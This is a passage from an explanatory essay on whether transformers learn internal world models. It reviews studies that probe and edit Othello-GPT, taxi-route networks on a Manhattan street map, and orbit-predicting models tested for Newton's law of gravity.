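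Memorising games can't explain this. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on ordinary games, including those with the missing opening, was still only 0.02%.

A probe could read the board from this network's internal activity, but that doesn't show that the network used the board. As Beckmann and Queloz point out, any model that predicts its data efficiently will contain something that correlates with whatever produced the data.

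Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's activity until the probe's output showed a different board, with one disc's colour reversed, and checked which moves the network then predicted as legal. They counted as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out. Judged against the new board, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the change and 0.12 after. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, where the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network had never been trained on such boards, so it must have been computing its moves from the edited representation.

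These edits show what causes the network's moves, but not that it could answer questions about causes in general. The problem of the two houses also doesn't arise in Othello, because every move is an action, nothing else affects the board, and no hidden strategy influences the choice of moves in the random games.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gives a much simpler description of the same representation. Li and colleagues had needed a probe that was itself a small network, because a *linear* probe, which only takes weighted sums, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy when Nanda and colleagues used it to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black, white or empty. The improvement makes sense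 because the rules are the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues could also change a disc's owner in the representation just by adding one list of numbers to the activity in each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

The internal board explains only part of how the network chooses its moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game onwards, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are empty, most of them may be legal moves, so a shortcut is often good enough. Editing the internal board still changed the network's moves in these late positions, which suggests that it uses both methods. In 2024, jylin04 (a pseudonym) and colleagues went further and described Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules of thumb. The network could still have an internal board if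 many of these rules together produce it. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe can read the board even from a single-layer version of the network, so computing the board doesn't require many successive steps.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven kinds of language model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. Neither of the two main types of transformer was clearly better, and the amount of data made much more difference. When trained on 2,000 random games, the models without earlier language training chose illegal moves between 36% and 74% of the time. With the full set, the rate fell below 0.1% for all of them. Earlier training on language often made the models worse. Predicting two moves in a row was harder, with errors of about 3% to 6% even on the full set.

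### A taxi driver's map

Predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a network has learned the state of its world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variation on Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that always lists all seven columns as legal is right in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

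They proposed two stricter tests. In the first, *compression*, a model should allow the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same state. In the second, *distinction*, it should identify the continuations possible after only one of two sequences that lead to different states.

They applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each ride was a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". Each transformer learned to predict the next turn from one of three collections of routes: the shortest routes, the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and random walks. The last column of the table shows how often a transformer still produced a valid route when the researchers replaced 10% of its turns with random legal ones.

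| Training rides | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Altered shortest routes | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Without detours, all three networks produced valid routes at least 96% of the time. The researchers also drew the street map that best fitted each network's routes. Even the map for the network trained on random walks contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's mistakes weren't just random errors. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were far from recovering the real street map.

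Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the network trained on random walks and came to a different conclusion. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited that activity to move the taxi to a different intersection next to its destination, the network chose the correct turn from the new intersection in 93% of 200 cases, compared with none without the edit and 8% when they used random intersections. They also found a "compass" that encoded the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but could rarely reach distant destinations.

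They traced the failures to the network losing track of the taxi's location, although it had learned a good map. The network stores over 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the true intersection is weak, noise can make the pattern for another one stronger. The network may then choose a turn that doesn't exist at the taxi's real location. This happened mostly on long rides when the taxi was still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of those in training but 5.4% of those in the test. The compression test was misleading for a similar reason. In 94 of the 146 pairs of routes they examined, the network identified the correct intersection after both routes but failed the test because it went wrong later, on the difficult continuations.

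If this diagnosis is right, strengthening the network's representation of its correct position should help. Doing so after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. With frequent detours chosen to be as awkward as possible, success rose only from 63% to 72%. Losing track of its position therefore explains some of the network's failures, but many remained after the correction. Anyone relying on the network for directions would also have reason to prefer Vafa and colleagues' standard, because an internal map is of little use if the network keeps using it incorrectly.

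The poor results with the shortest routes come mostly from the data. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 17% of intersections from the network trained on altered shortest routes. It had the same design and objective as the network trained on random walks, but fewer rides to learn from. A plausible causal explanation is that the destination determines every turn in a shortest route, so a learner never finds out what happens after a wrong one. Random walks include such turns because chance determines them, much as it sets the lamp in a proper experiment, and a detour is an intervention on the route.

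The training objective and the network's design had smaller effects. A narrower network trained on random walks got lost less often than the large one. When the network was also trained to predict its own next internal state, Beckmann and colleagues could recover 95% of the streets, up from 82%. One would expect this improvement, since streets connect one position to the next.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. The network trained on random games did well on both of their tests and handled forced moves, while the one trained on championship games failed. Randomness may not fully explain the difference, because the first network had 20 million training games and the second only about 110,000. When Yuan and Søgaard used 20,000 games of each kind, the models trained on championship games made fewer illegal moves, though each group was tested only on its own kind of game.

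### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems and tested whether it had learned the force that Isaac Newton used to explain planetary orbits. Kepler had already predicted where the planets would go by describing their orbits as ellipses, but Newton's force also applies to falling apples and the tides.

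Its predictions were excellent, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. In our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest badly. They also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to find the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law is

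$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. For one sample of solar systems the program found that the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all, and it found a different formula for each of the other four samples. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

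Some of this failure may come from the data. A planet twice as heavy follows almost exactly the same orbit, because the stronger force has twice the mass to move. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, but a record of positions contains very little information about that mass. This could explain poor force predictions across thousands of solar systems with different planets. It explains them less well in our own solar system, where each planet's mass stays the same and could be calculated from a few true forces.

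The researchers also used a more general test, called an *inductive bias probe*. They trained a network further on many small, invented tasks whose answers depended only on the true state of its world, such as the Othello board. If the network had learned to represent the board, it should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same board. Transformers already trained on Othello did so no more often than transformers that learned the invented tasks from scratch, with scores of 0.70 and 0.71 out of 1. Architecture made a difference in a simpler world, where a token moved along a line of five positions. An LSTM scored 0.78 there, and a transformer scored 0.48.

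The training objective probably contributed to the Othello result. When the researchers trained a network to output the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Distinguishing two boards with the same legal moves doesn't help a network trained only to predict the next move make that prediction. Beckmann and colleagues found the same tendency in the taxi network, which gave similar patterns to intersections with the same exits. They think this similarity helps the network, because a taxi that confuses two such intersections can still make a legal turn. The network could still tell the intersections apart despite the similar patterns.

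In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the design of the orbit-predicting transformer for its failure to learn gravity. Vafa and colleagues had given it coordinates as symbols rather than numbers. They divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own symbol with a random starting code, so the network began with no information that interval 3,500 was next to interval 3,501. After training on 20 billion symbols, it had only partly learned how the intervals were arranged. The best linear probe accounted for 86% of the variation in the coordinates, leaving enough error to blur a circular orbit into a cloud. Because gravity depends on distance, a network can't calculate it without representing distances accurately. In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of intervals more than doubled the data needed to learn an equally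 good map.

They then gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small mistakes built up until the predicted planet fell into its sun or flew away, but adding a little noise to the positions during training fixed this. This network predicted orbits better than networks that used intervals, but it still hadn't found Newton's law. When it could look back over 100 positions, it learned Kepler's method of describing the orbit as an ellipse. A probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's activity almost perfectly, but the force less accurately.

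To get Newton's, Liu and colleagues let the network see only the last two positions. Two points are too few to fit an ellipse directly, but they are enough to calculate the next position from the force. If $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $M$ is the mass of its sun and $\Delta t$ is a short time between steps, then approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} = 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\mathbf{r}_t}{\lVert\mathbf{r}_t\rVert^3}\,(\Delta t)^2.$$

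The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. With this restriction, a linear probe accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the force, compared with about 90% for the network given 100 positions. The orbits and the objective were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the number of positions each network was given.

However, the networks with a longer context, which used Kepler's method, made more accurate predictions than those that used Newton's, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's method.

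The two methods would differ more if something, such as an asteroid, knocked the planet onto a new path. A network that calculates forces from the last two positions should predict the new path correctly once both positions come from after the collision, while one that fits an ellipse to the last 100 would keep using the old orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based method would have this kind of advantage in unfamiliar situations. Their solution relies on every sun in their data having the same mass. If the masses differed, two positions wouldn't be enough to determine whether a planet was orbiting a heavy sun or a light one, and the network would need at least a third to calculate how sharply the path was bending.
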